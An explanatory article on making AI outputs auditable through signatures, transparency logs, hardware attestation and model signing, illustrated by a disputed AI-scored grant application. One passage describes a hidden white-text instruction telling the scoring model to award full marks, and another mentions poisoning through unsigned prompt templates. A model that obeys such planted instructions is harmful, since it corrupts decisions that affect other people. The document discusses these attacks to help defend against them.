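# Transparency logs and hardware attestation for verifying AI outputs

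## What a signature on an AI output does not prove

Transparency logs and hardware attestation let outsiders check what an AI system did without relying on its operator's word. A transparency log is a public list that can only be added to, so nobody can secretly change or remove an entry. Hardware attestation is a processor's signed report on the software it has started. Both techniques were in use before they were applied to AI. Transparency logs already hold the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, and cloud companies offer attestation to customers who want to know what is running on a rented machine. In 2026, several papers and draft standards proposed applying both techniques, along with ordinary digital signatures, to individual AI answers, so that a third party could examine the evidence months later.

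Suppose a public agency that funds research uses a language model to score grant proposals against a rubric. One proposal gets 62 points out of 100, and the agency signs a record of the score with its cryptographic key. A review panel sees the score and rejects the proposal. The applicant contests the decision because she suspects that the agency used a cheaper model than it had announced, that the model never saw her last ten pages, or that an official changed the score. The agency answers that the signature on the record is valid.

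*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) presents a system for this setting, where the agency also wants to keep the model and rubric secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. Funders are already testing AI evaluation. In November 2026 the Estonian Research Council was comparing AI assessments of already evaluated proposals with those of human experts, according to ERR News' *Prorector*, and Mari Moora, the University of Tartu's vice rector for research, asked how anyone could meaningfully challenge a funding decision that an AI output had influenced. UKRI, the British public research funder, has announced a similar trial on past applications.

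### What a valid signature establishes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's digest. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same digest, and finding a different file with that digest is infeasible in practice. An agency can therefore publish the digest of a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) to commit itself to that exact file without disclosing it.

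A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails.

An answer record is a signed statement about one AI output, usually containing digests of the model, the input and the output. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) specifies a similar but deliberately smaller record. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Each record contains a company's decision to let a request through to a model or block it, along with a digest of the request, the model's name and a time. The draft calls these records receipts, a word that log specifications use for something else.

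A valid signature on such a record proves that the holder of the private key signed the fields and that nobody else has altered them since. It does not prove that the fields are accurate, because the issuer could have entered any model name or time. The digest of the request lets someone who already has the request confirm a match, but it does not show that anyone ever sent that request to the issuer. The signature also does not prove who the issuer is. A forger could put his own public key in the record, so the person checking has to get the right key from somewhere else.

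The signature therefore addresses only part of the applicant's complaint. The check fails if someone without access to the key changed 72 to 62 after signing. But it succeeds if the change came before signing, if whoever controls the key later signs a second record with a lower score and the old date, or if the agency ran the wrong model on a shortened proposal and signed a record describing the right model and the full text.

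The maker of a record can write something false and sign it correctly, which is the trust gap at issuance. The signature then protects the record against undetected changes, whether or not it is true. This gap matters most in a dispute because, as Chueayen observes, the party under question is often the one that produced the record. A thief who copies the private key can also sign false records, and can date them to before the theft.

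### Evidence from outside the signer

Three further tools supply evidence that does not rest on the signer's word alone.

A transparency log is a public list. New entries can be added, but the operator cannot change or remove existing ones without detection. When the operator adds a record, it returns a log receipt, which is a signed proof that the record is in the list. This proof usually relies on a Merkle tree, which combines the digests of all entries into a single digest.

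A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The operator's system software cannot read or alter what runs inside it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide TEEs on servers.

Remote attestation lets a distant party check what software started in a TEE. The hardware signs a report containing a measurement, which is a digest of that software and its configuration. The recipient compares the measurement with a reference value from a source other than the machine. She also checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the report includes a fresh random number she chose, so that no one can reuse an old report.

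Logging a signed statement does not prove that it is true. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), the IETF's standard for logs of signed statements, states that issuers can register false statements and that registration proves only who made them. Logging does make issuers accountable, because the agency cannot later deny having issued the 62, or replace it with another number, without leaving a trace.

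With attestation, the signing key can be kept inside the TEE, available to the program but not to the agency's staff. To put a false score on a record, the staff would have to change the program, which would also change its measurement. How much protection this gives depends on what the program does before it signs.

### Five claims about one answer

"The record is genuine" can mean at least five things, each stronger than the one before. The table lists these meanings alongside the available tools, including recomputation and mathematical proof, which check the calculation directly and need no special hardware.

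| Claim | Signature | Transparency log | Hardware attestation | Recomputation or mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This party issued the record | Yes, with a public key from a trusted source | Makes denial harder | Can tie the key to a program | No |
| 2. The record existed by a given time and has not changed | Shows changes by others; no evidence of time | Yes, from the time of entry | No | No |
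| 3. A known program on genuine hardware produced it | No | No | Yes, if the hardware is sound and the key belongs to the program | Bears on the calculation, not the machine |
| 4. Known weights and a known input were used | No | Can hold the published digests | Only if the program checks the weights and hashes the real input | Yes, where feasible |
| 5. The answer is correct or safe | No | No | No | No |

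A signature is enough to prove the first claim, provided that the applicant has the agency's true public key and the agency has kept its private key secret. The signature also protects the agency, because the applicant cannot forge a record that gives her 90 points.

The second claim needs a time source that the agency does not control, such as a log or a timestamp authority, which is a service that signs digests together with the time. Either one shows the latest time the record could have been created, but not when the model ran. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) makes this point about logs. A log also contains no trace of a record that the issuer never submitted. If the agency runs the model five times on the same proposal and logs only the lowest score, everything in the log is still authentic and on time. Birkholz and colleagues advise against accepting any signed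 statement that lacks a log receipt, which stops the agency from relying on an unlogged record but does not reveal the other four scores.

Tsyrulnikov's draft is mainly about the third claim. It defines an answer record signed by a program inside a TEE and lists the assumptions the record depends on. The hardware must measure and isolate the program correctly. The program must hash the data it really processed. The signing key must belong to the attested program, and somebody must validate the hardware's report against the vendor's certificates. If one of these assumptions fails, the corresponding guarantee is void. Even when they all hold, the hardware usually produces its report when the program starts, not for each answer. The evidence then shows that a key belonging to an attested program signed the record, but not whether this particular inference took place at the stated time.

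It is easy to slide from the third claim to the fourth. But a known program can load any file of weights, just as a known media player can play any film. Tsyrulnikov warns that a model digest in the record does not by itself prove that the program loaded those weights, and that digests of a request and a response do not prove that the second is the model's answer to the first. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, write the missing property as an equation:

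Output = Program(Input)

In the funding case, the program is the model together with the rubric and the settings, and the input is the proposal. Either can differ from what the record describes. The agency might lose the applicant's last ten pages when it converts her PDF to plain text, while the record contains an accurate digest of the full PDF. Similarly, software that speeds up a model may round its weights, so the model that runs differs slightly from the file whose digest everyone has. To support the fourth claim, attestation has to cover the steps that load the weights and prepare the input. A mathematical proof avoids relying on the hardware. The provider publishes a digest of the weights and proves that the output follows from those weights and that input. According to Allen and colleagues, such proofs still require too much computation to be practical for large language models.

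No tool in the table proves the fifth claim. Bicakci concedes that, under his own design, a badly trained model applied consistently yields poor evaluations that still pass attestation, and a rubric that favours a certain style of proposal will still favour it. In May 2026 a US federal judge blocked the cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants after staff of the Department of Government Efficiency had used ChatGPT to pick out grants to end. According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, one of them had given the chatbot hundreds of grant descriptions and asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" without defining DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Signed and logged records could have documented the questions and answers, but they could not have settled whether an anthology of fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union belonged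 on the list, or whether the government could lawfully choose grants that way.

The first four claims still matter to someone in the applicant's position. Moora distinguished errors of judgement from procedural shortcomings, and using the wrong model or a truncated proposal is a procedural shortcoming. Evidence on the first four claims can show whether either happened. If neither did, the parties are left to argue about the judgement.

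### Who could cheat, and what they would gain

Anyone who relies on this evidence still has to trust somebody. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the IETF's general description of attestation. It treats trust as a choice that one party makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of that system that may or may not justify the choice. Whether the choice is a good one depends partly on the parties' motives.

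The provider runs the model and issues the answer. Here the provider is the agency, perhaps supported by a commercial AI company. It has the most to gain from a false record. Substituting a smaller model saves money, and altering a score can help a favoured applicant. An agency that discovers after the funding round that it had loaded last year's rubric also has an obvious reason not to disclose the mistake. The provider is best placed to exploit the trust gap at issuance because it normally holds the signing key.

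The infrastructure operator, typically a cloud company, owns the machines. It might want to read the model's weights or the unpublished research in the proposals, and a corrupt employee could sell a better score. A TEE only partly protects against this party. Allen and colleagues explain that the TEEs in today's servers resist software attacks, but users still have to rely on the cloud company to keep people with physical access from tampering with the hardware. If the agency runs the model on its own servers, it is both provider and infrastructure operator, so the party with the strongest motive to tamper also has physical access to the hardware.

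The hardware vendor makes the processor and vouches for the keys that sign attestation reports. It has little interest in one grant, but it could lose sales by admitting a flaw. Allen and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, that a manufacturer and a spy agency could work together to produce valid reports for a fake TEE. The technical design does not rule this out. Such collusion is a remote concern for a rejected grant proposal, but would be less so if the disputed output concerned military or intelligence matters.

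The log operator could leave out an entry or present a split view, showing one history to the applicant and another to the auditor. It would mostly do so as a favour to the provider or under pressure from it, and the risk is greatest when the provider runs the log itself.

The last party is the verifier, which checks the attestation report against the reference values. An applicant is unlikely to do this herself, so she will depend on a verifier, which in turn depends on the hardware vendor. A verifier that works for the agency has a reason to pass whatever the agency sends. Someone independent also needs to maintain the reference values. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved configurations, since a successful check would then show only that the agency ran what it had approved.

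The applicant could also try to manipulate the result by hiding an instruction to give her full marks, written in white text on a white page. If the model obeyed, the record of its answer could still satisfy the first four claims.

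## Fixing the code, weights and settings to be checked

An attestation report identifies software only by its digest. Without a reference value to compare the digest with, the applicant could verify the signature on a report from a genuine processor and still not know what program scored her proposal.

How a verifier gets a reference value depends on what the agency makes public. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that a verifier with the source code can build the program and compute the digest herself, provided the build gives the same result everywhere. If only the finished program is public, she can hash that. If neither is public, she has to take the reference value from the supplier, and a match then shows only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE".

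Before the first proposal arrives, the agency therefore has to list everything that can affect a score, compute a digest for each item, tie those digests to the measured environment, and publish them before anyone has a reason to change them.

### From source code to measurement

The agency starts by publishing the source code of the program that loads the model, prepares the proposals and signs the answers. If it cannot publish the code, it can deposit a copy in escrow with a third party, who will release it under agreed conditions.

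Outsiders also need to know that the running program came from that source. Two builds of the same source often have different digests because build tools put timestamps and folder names in the output. A reproducible build removes such differences, or records the build environment so that others can recreate it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, are reproducible in its continuous rebuild tests.

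Whole virtual machine images are harder to reproduce. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the TEE system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta had made progress towards images that outsiders could reproduce, but that full reproducibility remained difficult. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI services in TEEs, has GitHub's servers build its public code and record the resulting measurement in a public log. The customer's software compares this measurement with the one in the attestation report. Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) acknowledges that customers still have to trust GitHub and the compiler, and describes reproducible builds as work in progress.

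An attestable build is an alternative to a reproducible build. A public build program runs inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a report linking the digest of the source to the measurement of the result. Nobody has to repeat the build, and the source can stay secret. But the verifier must be able to inspect the build program, or she would have to trust whoever supplied it.

### What a client may conclude

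Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, state exactly what this preparation achieves. Their system, AEGIS, is a router that passes requests from AI agents to model providers. Part of it runs inside a TEE because the router's operator might read or alter the traffic. It works in four steps:

1. Publish: the operator builds source *s* with recipe *R*, obtains the measurement *m* = Build(*s*, *R*), signs all three and enters them in a transparency log.
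2. Audit: the client reads the source, checks the signature and the log's proofs, and repeats the build.
3. Pin: if her result equals *m*, her software stores it as the only measurement it will accept.
4. Attest: for each session, her software asks for a fresh attestation report and sends nothing unless the report contains the pinned measurement.

Their measurement-anchoring lemma says that any plaintext the client's software then releases reaches only a TEE running the image built from the source she audited. The lemma has four assumptions. The build must be deterministic, nobody can find two different images with the same measurement, nobody can forge the operator's signature, and the hardware signs reports only for images that it really loaded. The attacker's chance of success has this bound:

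Adv(anchoring) ≤ Adv(forged report) + Adv(collision) + Adv(forged signature)

Adv, short for advantage, is the probability that an attacker with realistic computing power succeeds. The proof rules out one attack at a time. If the report is genuine, the TEE is running an image with the pinned measurement. If there is no collision, that image is the one the client built. If the signature is genuine, the operator signed that source and no other. The attacker can therefore succeed only by forging a report, finding a collision or forging a signature, so Adv is at most the sum of those three probabilities, each of which is negligible.

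A second lemma shows that if the log is also sound, an honest verifier accepts only a measurement whose source the operator has signed, the log has recorded, and a rebuild confirms. The operator therefore cannot give one client a special version and hide it from everyone else.

Neither lemma rules out dishonest behavior in the source code, so someone still has to read it. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of the router to 851 lines for this reason. When they planted ten faults in a test version, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. They treat this as a sign that commodity tools can review such code, but not as proof that an audit would catch everything. A program that runs a language model is much larger, so auditing it would be harder.

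The lemma also does not cover models, because AEGIS does not contain one. If the agency's system met the same conditions, the applicant could conclude which program received her proposal, but she would need that program to identify the weights to learn which model scored it.

### Weights, prompts and other settings

The launch measurement usually does not cover the weights, because they are large, they change on a different schedule from the code, and the serving software typically downloads them when it starts. The measured program therefore has to hash the weights as it loads them and put the resulting digest into the attestation evidence. The verifier can trust this digest because she has checked the code that computed it.

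Hashing many gigabytes of weights for every answer would be slow. *KNOX* (2026), a design for keeping AI agents within set rules, hashes the weights once per run and the inputs and outputs at every call. This is sound only if the weights stay in protected memory. If the program hashes a file on disk and reads it again later, the operator can swap the file in between.

The agency also has to hash the right file. Developers usually sign full-precision weights, but many users run a quantized (rounded) copy. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that none recorded enough about the build environment for an outsider to rebuild the file. For four repositories, the published information alone reproduced none of the 4-bit files tested. After Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models,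 the missing rounding recipe, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary x86 processors. The agency should therefore publish the digest of the file it actually runs, along with everything needed to derive that file from the model it announced.

Several other items can change a score while the weights stay the same:

- **Adapters.** These are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, hash the adapter together with the base model at start-up.
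- **The system prompt.** These are the standing instructions, which here would include the rubric. Duddu and He include the prompt in the signed evidence for each answer. For WhatsApp's message summaries, Cloudflare keeps a log of prompt hashes, according to NCC Group (2025), another firm that Meta hired to assess the system.
- **Sampling settings.** These control how randomly the model chooses its words, so the same proposal can get different scores under different settings. The agency can fix them in the measured code or hash them separately.
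- **The container policy.** A container is a packaged program, and the policy lists which containers may start inside the virtual machine. Imamura describes three checks: the launch measurement must match the expected base system, the policy's digest must match the expected policy, and the container's digest inside the policy must match the expected container.

Secret items need a long random value added before hashing. Otherwise, someone who guesses the text of a short rubric, for example, can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the published digest.

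### Signing and publishing the set

The agency now needs to sign all of these items as one set. It can sign the model files in a standard format, OpenSSF Model Signing, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). The signing tool hashes each file and writes the file paths and hashes into a manifest, which the publisher signs using an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore. Sigstore ties a signature to an online login and, as *Sentry* (2025) explains, records identities and signatures in a transparency log.

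Publishers have started to use the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the format. Fewer systems check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that enforcement was still manual when a server downloads a model, and proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used serving platform. Delay is not much of an obstacle, because hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time. Hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

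The agency should sign the templates, adapter, prompt, sampling settings, container policy and reference measurements along with the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through prompt templates and metadata files that publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack. If the agency enters the signed set in a public log before the funding round opens, it cannot later swap in last year's rubric without leaving a trace.

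### Attesting how a model was made

The published set identifies a model but does not show where it came from. If the agency says it fine-tuned a public model on past funding decisions, the applicant might want evidence.

Laminator, a 2025 system, produces such evidence by running machine-learning operations inside Intel SGX, a TEE that isolates a single program. It hashes the inputs and outputs and has the hardware sign the result. It can attest to how an attribute is distributed in a dataset, what data and settings a model was trained with, how the model scored on a test, and how it answered a query. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* reports overheads of at most 2.05% for attesting to the distribution of an attribute and below 0.4% for training and evaluation. But Laminator handles only small classifiers, because SGX cannot run large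 generative models efficiently.

Its successor, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), is built on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with its own attestation. It adds proofs for preprocessing data, fine-tuning, quantization and whole chat sessions. The proofs can be chained by matching model digests, which shows that the fine-tuned model is the one that was quantized and that the quantized model is the one that answered a query. Such a chain would also link a quantized file to its signed original without anyone reproducing the file bit for bit.

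PAL\*M hashes a model in the ordinary way, but training data may be too large for protected memory. The data then stays on a disk that the operator controls, and the program reads records in random order. Hashing the whole file beforehand would not help, because the operator could alter a record afterwards. PAL\*M instead measures each record as the program reads it, using a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order:

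MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here *b* ranges over the distinct records, h(*b*) turns a record into a number, and M_b is the number of times *b* occurs. The multiplication takes place in a finite field, which keeps the result at a fixed size. Each record includes its index number, so the result changes if the operator supplies record 7 when the program requests record 12. Publishers normally give an ordinary hash of a dataset, so a further proof shows that both hashes come from the same data.

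The table shows run times on the same protected machine with and without PAL\*M. In the first three rows the data stayed on disk.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute distribution, BookCorpus dataset | 331.7 min | 577.0 min |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s |
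| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| Session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s |

Measuring a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds whatever the operation, which is short compared with a training step but long compared with counting words. With the dataset in protected memory, the first operation took only a few seconds longer than without PAL\*M. The single answer took three times as long, mainly because hashing took about 27 seconds, while producing the attestation took less than a second. An agency that scores thousands of proposals with one model would need to hash the weights only once.

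### When the weights are secret

Even if the agency keeps its weights secret, the applicant can check that it used the same model for her as for her competitors, by comparing the model digests in their attested records. But matching digests don't tell her whether that model was the announced one, a cheaper one, or one trained to favour certain universities.

Mathematical proofs of inference have the same limit. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that the verifier accepts if some set of weights matches the provider's published commitment and produces the answer under the declared architecture. Poor-quality weights can also meet this condition.

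One way to learn more is to have an auditor examine the weights and training records in confidence and sign a statement about the model identified by that digest. The auditor can follow up on anything suspicious, but the applicant has to trust the auditor's skill and independence, even though the agency may be paying for the audit. Every new version also needs a new examination.

Escrow allows the weights to be examined later. The agency deposits them before the funding round, and the escrow holder confirms that they match the published digest. If a dispute arises, an expert can rerun the proposal through the model or try tests that nobody had thought of earlier. However, the deposit proves little until someone opens it, and it creates another copy that could be stolen.

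The third option is attested evaluation. Imamura proposes running a public test program on the secret weights inside a TEE, which signs the model digest, the test settings and the result. The applicant then looks for the same digest in the record of her score. No person has to see the weights. But the evidence covers only what the test measured, and a developer could run many tests and publish only the favorable results. Imamura therefore advises those who rely on the results to prescribe the tests themselves. His prototype checks Python code, and he only sketches how the method would work for a language model, but PAL\*M has produced attested benchmark results for models with up to 8 billion parameters.

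Escrow seems the most useful of the three for a contested grant, because the applicant may object to something no earlier test covered. Attested evaluation suits routine checks between disputes.

### What the measurement often leaves out

Mistakes in this preparation are hard to notice because the attestation report remains valid. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system loaded environment variables, which are settings for programs, after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used an environment variable to load malicious code. The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe the available hardware to the operating system. A malicious host could have added a fake device to these tables to gain access to protected memory.

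Trail of Bits recommends testing what happens when components misbehave. A simple test is to change one item, restart the system and compare the new evidence with the old. If no digest changes, the measurement does not cover that item.

| Omission | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Settings loaded after launch | Staff load their own code | Changing a setting leaves the measurement the same |
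| Hardware tables | A fake device reads protected memory | Changing a table leaves the measurement the same |
| Graphics processor's driver and firmware | The model runs on altered or unprotected equipment | The evidence lacks a report from the graphics processor, or its values match no reference value |
| Libraries outside the hashed program | An update changes the program's behaviour | The program loads files that have no published digest |
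| Prompt templates and adapters | The model receives altered text or behaves differently | The signed manifest does not list them |
| Weights checked only at download | Another program replaces them before use | The digest comes from the download tool, not the program that runs the model |

Meta fixed the first problem by restricting what environment variables may contain and rejecting dangerous ones. It fixed the second with a custom bootloader that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

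## Getting and checking a hardware attestation

Once the agency has published its reference values, someone has to obtain and check a report from the machine that scores the proposals. RFC 9334, the attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides this work into three roles. The attester is the machine being checked, and it produces signed claims about itself, called evidence. The verifier evaluates the evidence and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide whether to go ahead.

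In the funding case, the attester is the agency's confidential virtual machine. The relying party is the applicant's software, which is about to upload her unpublished research. The verifier can be part of that software or an outside service. RFC 9334 describes two arrangements. In the background-check model, the applicant's software receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the agency's machine gets a result from the verifier in advance and presents it to each applicant's software. The verifier then doesn't have to check evidence for every upload, but the result may be hours old by the time an applicant's software receives it.

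Intel, NVIDIA and Microsoft run verification services. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (2026), DigiCert, which issues website certificates, will also check machines in Google's cloud. An outside verifier is useful to applicants who do not want the cloud company to vouch for its own machines.

### From launch to signed report

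The host's hypervisor, which manages virtual machines, creates the virtual machine and copies the initial software into its memory. On an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, a separate security processor inside the chip hashes each page of memory as the hypervisor adds it. The final digest is the launch measurement. On Intel processors with TDX, a module signed by Intel computes the measurement. The host cannot change the measurement after the launch.

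The first software is often just firmware, which then starts a bootloader, an operating system and finally the program that runs the model. To cover these later stages, each one hashes the next before starting it. TDX has four registers for the resulting digests. Software cannot overwrite a register, but can only extend it:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ d)

Here *d* is the digest of the next component, ‖ joins two values and H is the hash function. The final value depends on every component and their order, so a malicious program that starts late cannot erase the record that it was loaded. SEV-SNP has no such registers, so builders either put the digests of the later components into the launch image or add a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which imitates a separate security chip.

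The applicant's software now sends its fresh random number, called a nonce. The program in the virtual machine puts the nonce, or a digest that includes it, in a 64-byte field called report data and requests a report from the hardware. The hardware copies this field into the report without interpreting it.

The nonce prevents the reuse of old reports only if nobody can predict it. Keylime, an open-source tool for attesting machines that have a TPM, used a fixed nonce in one of its protocols. Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* explains that an attacker with full control of a machine could collect valid reports, then compromise the system and send the old reports whenever the verifier requested one.

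On AMD processors the security processor signs the report. On Intel processors the hardware first makes a report that only software on the same machine can check. A small Intel program called the quoting enclave checks it and signs a version for outsiders, called a quote. The main fields are similar:

| Field | Contents | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | Digest of the first software in memory | Identifies what started |
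| Later measurements (TDX) | Digests of components that started afterwards | Covers the operating system and programs |
| Report data | 64 bytes chosen by software in the virtual machine | Shows freshness and can tie the report to a key |
| Host data or configuration ID | A value that the operator sets at launch | Often holds the digest of the container policy |
| Policy or attributes | Settings, including permission to debug | Shows whether the host can read the memory |
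| Security versions | Version numbers of the processor's firmware | Shows whether known flaws remain |
| Chip identifier | A number unique to the processor | Shows which machine it is |

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that AMD puts the chip identifier in the report itself, while Intel puts it in a certificate that normally accompanies the quote.

The debug permission is easy to overlook because it is separate from the launch measurement. If the operator starts the approved image with debugging on, the measurement still matches and the signature is still valid, but the host can read all of the machine's memory.

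### Checking the report

The verifier first checks who signed the attestation. In AMD's scheme, the signing key is derived from a secret in the chip and the firmware version. AMD issues a certificate for that key, and an intermediate certificate links it to AMD's root. In Intel's scheme, the quoting enclave's key chains to a certificate for the particular processor, which chains to Intel's root. The verifier must get the root certificate from the vendor rather than from the machine, and also needs the vendor's list of revoked certificates.

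AMD also offers cloud companies a different kind of key, which it derives from a seed assigned to each company. According to Sakurai, a certificate for this key shows which cloud company the report came from. That would help an applicant check whether their agency had kept a promise to use a particular cloud.

A valid chain shows that the processor is genuine but not that its firmware is up to date. Intel publishes a list of the status of each combination of security versions, such as up to date or out of date. For AMD, the verifier sets the lowest versions it will accept. An AMD chip with old firmware cannot sign with the key for a newer version, so the operator cannot claim to have installed an update without doing so.

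Someone also has to decide how long the agency may take to install a firmware update. Rejecting old firmware on the day a fix appears could block every upload just before a funding deadline, but allowing six months leaves a known vulnerability open. The verifier should keep a copy of the status list it used, because in a dispute, firmware that was current when the model scored the proposal may be out of date by the time the panel reviews the evidence.

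The verifier then compares the attestation with the reference values, which gets harder when several components share a machine. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains that updating any component changes the whole value of its TPM register, and the number of legitimate combinations multiplies. For example, four firmware versions and three bootloaders make twelve combinations. A verifier can avoid listing them all by asking for the machine's event log, which gives the digest of each component in order. The verifier recomputes the register from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and then looks up each component separately.

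### Bringing the GPU inside the boundary

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) or other accelerators, which are separate devices that the processor's report does not describe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out two designs for including them.

In the first design, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. Data can stay encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, so the software on the main processor only passes on data it cannot read and needs no TEE. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor can decrypt the data and re-encrypt it for the accelerator. This requires two TEEs, but ordinary serving software can prepare the input.

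In the second design, the accelerator lacks such features or the operator does not use them, and the TEE on the main processor is extended to include the accelerator. Either the hardware lets only the TEE reach the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, counts as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not completely secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. The first design gives better evidence for a disputed score, because the accelerator can identify itself and its firmware.

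NVIDIA's H100 supports the first design, normally with two TEEs. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The operator starts the GPU in confidential mode, which blocks outside access to its memory and turns off debugging features and performance counters.
2. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU.
3. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report on its firmware and configuration.
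4. The software checks the certificate chain to NVIDIA and compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values. It can do this itself or send the report to NVIDIA's verification service.
5. If the checks succeed, the software marks the GPU as ready and loads the weights.

The processor's report is enough if the applicant has audited the measured program and knows that it refuses to load a model onto an unverified GPU. Otherwise, the program can also send her the GPU's report and include a digest of it in the report data of the processor's report. Without that digest, the operator could attach a report from a GPU in another building. The security firm CENSUS tested joint attestation on Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. Its *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* describes using both Intel's and NVIDIA's verification services, so a client may have to combine two results.

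When a large model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU needs its own report, and the connections between them need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those connections outside the scope of their paper.

Attestation can also protect the weights. The agency stores them encrypted and keeps the decryption key in a key management service, which acts as another relying party. The program in the TEE sends this service an attestation report containing a new public key. If the report passes, the service encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so only the program can decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the key service is the cloud company's own, an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attestation.

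### The cost in speed

Checking a report is quick. Sakurai's 2026 measurements imply that checking takes about 14 milliseconds for a TDX report on the same machine, and about 120 milliseconds for an SGX report when the check includes a call to Microsoft's service. Producing and sending the report takes extra time. Sakurai also cites measurements of about 300 milliseconds for a report from a virtual TPM and 550 milliseconds for one from a physical TPM.

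The GPU adds a continuing delay because the virtual machine has to encrypt what it sends to the GPU and decrypt what comes back. The delay grows with the amount of data, so it slows loading many gigabytes of weights more than sending one proposal to a model already in GPU memory. The run times that Chantasantitam and colleagues measured for PAL\*M do not show this delay, because both of their set-ups ran on the same protected machine.

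### Tying the report to the connection

The applicant's software could still be talking to an impostor even if it has a fresh report from a genuine processor with current firmware and the right measurement. An attacker's server can forward her nonce to the agency's real machine, receive a genuine report and send it back to her. She would then upload her proposal to the attacker. The report proves that a suitable machine answered her nonce, but not that this machine is at the other end of her connection.

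Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, is meant to prevent impersonation. In a typical TLS 1.3 handshake, the client picks a secret *x* and sends gˣ, and the server picks a secret *y* and sends gʸ. Both can then compute gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they derive the encryption keys from it. The server also sends a certificate, which ties a public key to a name such as the agency's domain, and signs the handshake with the matching private key. *Attested Secure Channel Establishment* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the certificate gives no assurance about the software running on the server.

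Attested TLS joins the two kinds of evidence. In RA-TLS, which Intel developed for SGX, the program creates a key pair inside the TEE and puts a digest of the public key in the report data. It then places the signed report in an extension of its TLS certificate, as Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, describe. If *n* is the client's nonce and *pk* the server's public key, a version with a nonce can use

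report data = H(n ‖ pk)

The client recomputes this value from its own nonce and the key in the certificate. The server signs the handshake, which shows that it holds the matching private key. An attacker who only forwards the report does not have that key, so they cannot complete the handshake.

### Diversion and relay attacks

Researchers found gaps in this reasoning using ProVerif, a tool that searches for ways someone who controls the network could attack a protocol. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) reported that an IETF draft for attested TLS broke server authentication. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces the problem to how Intel's RA-TLS and the IETF draft send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate and sign the handshake with a temporary key. As a result,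 the client learns what software the server runs but no longer checks whose server it is.

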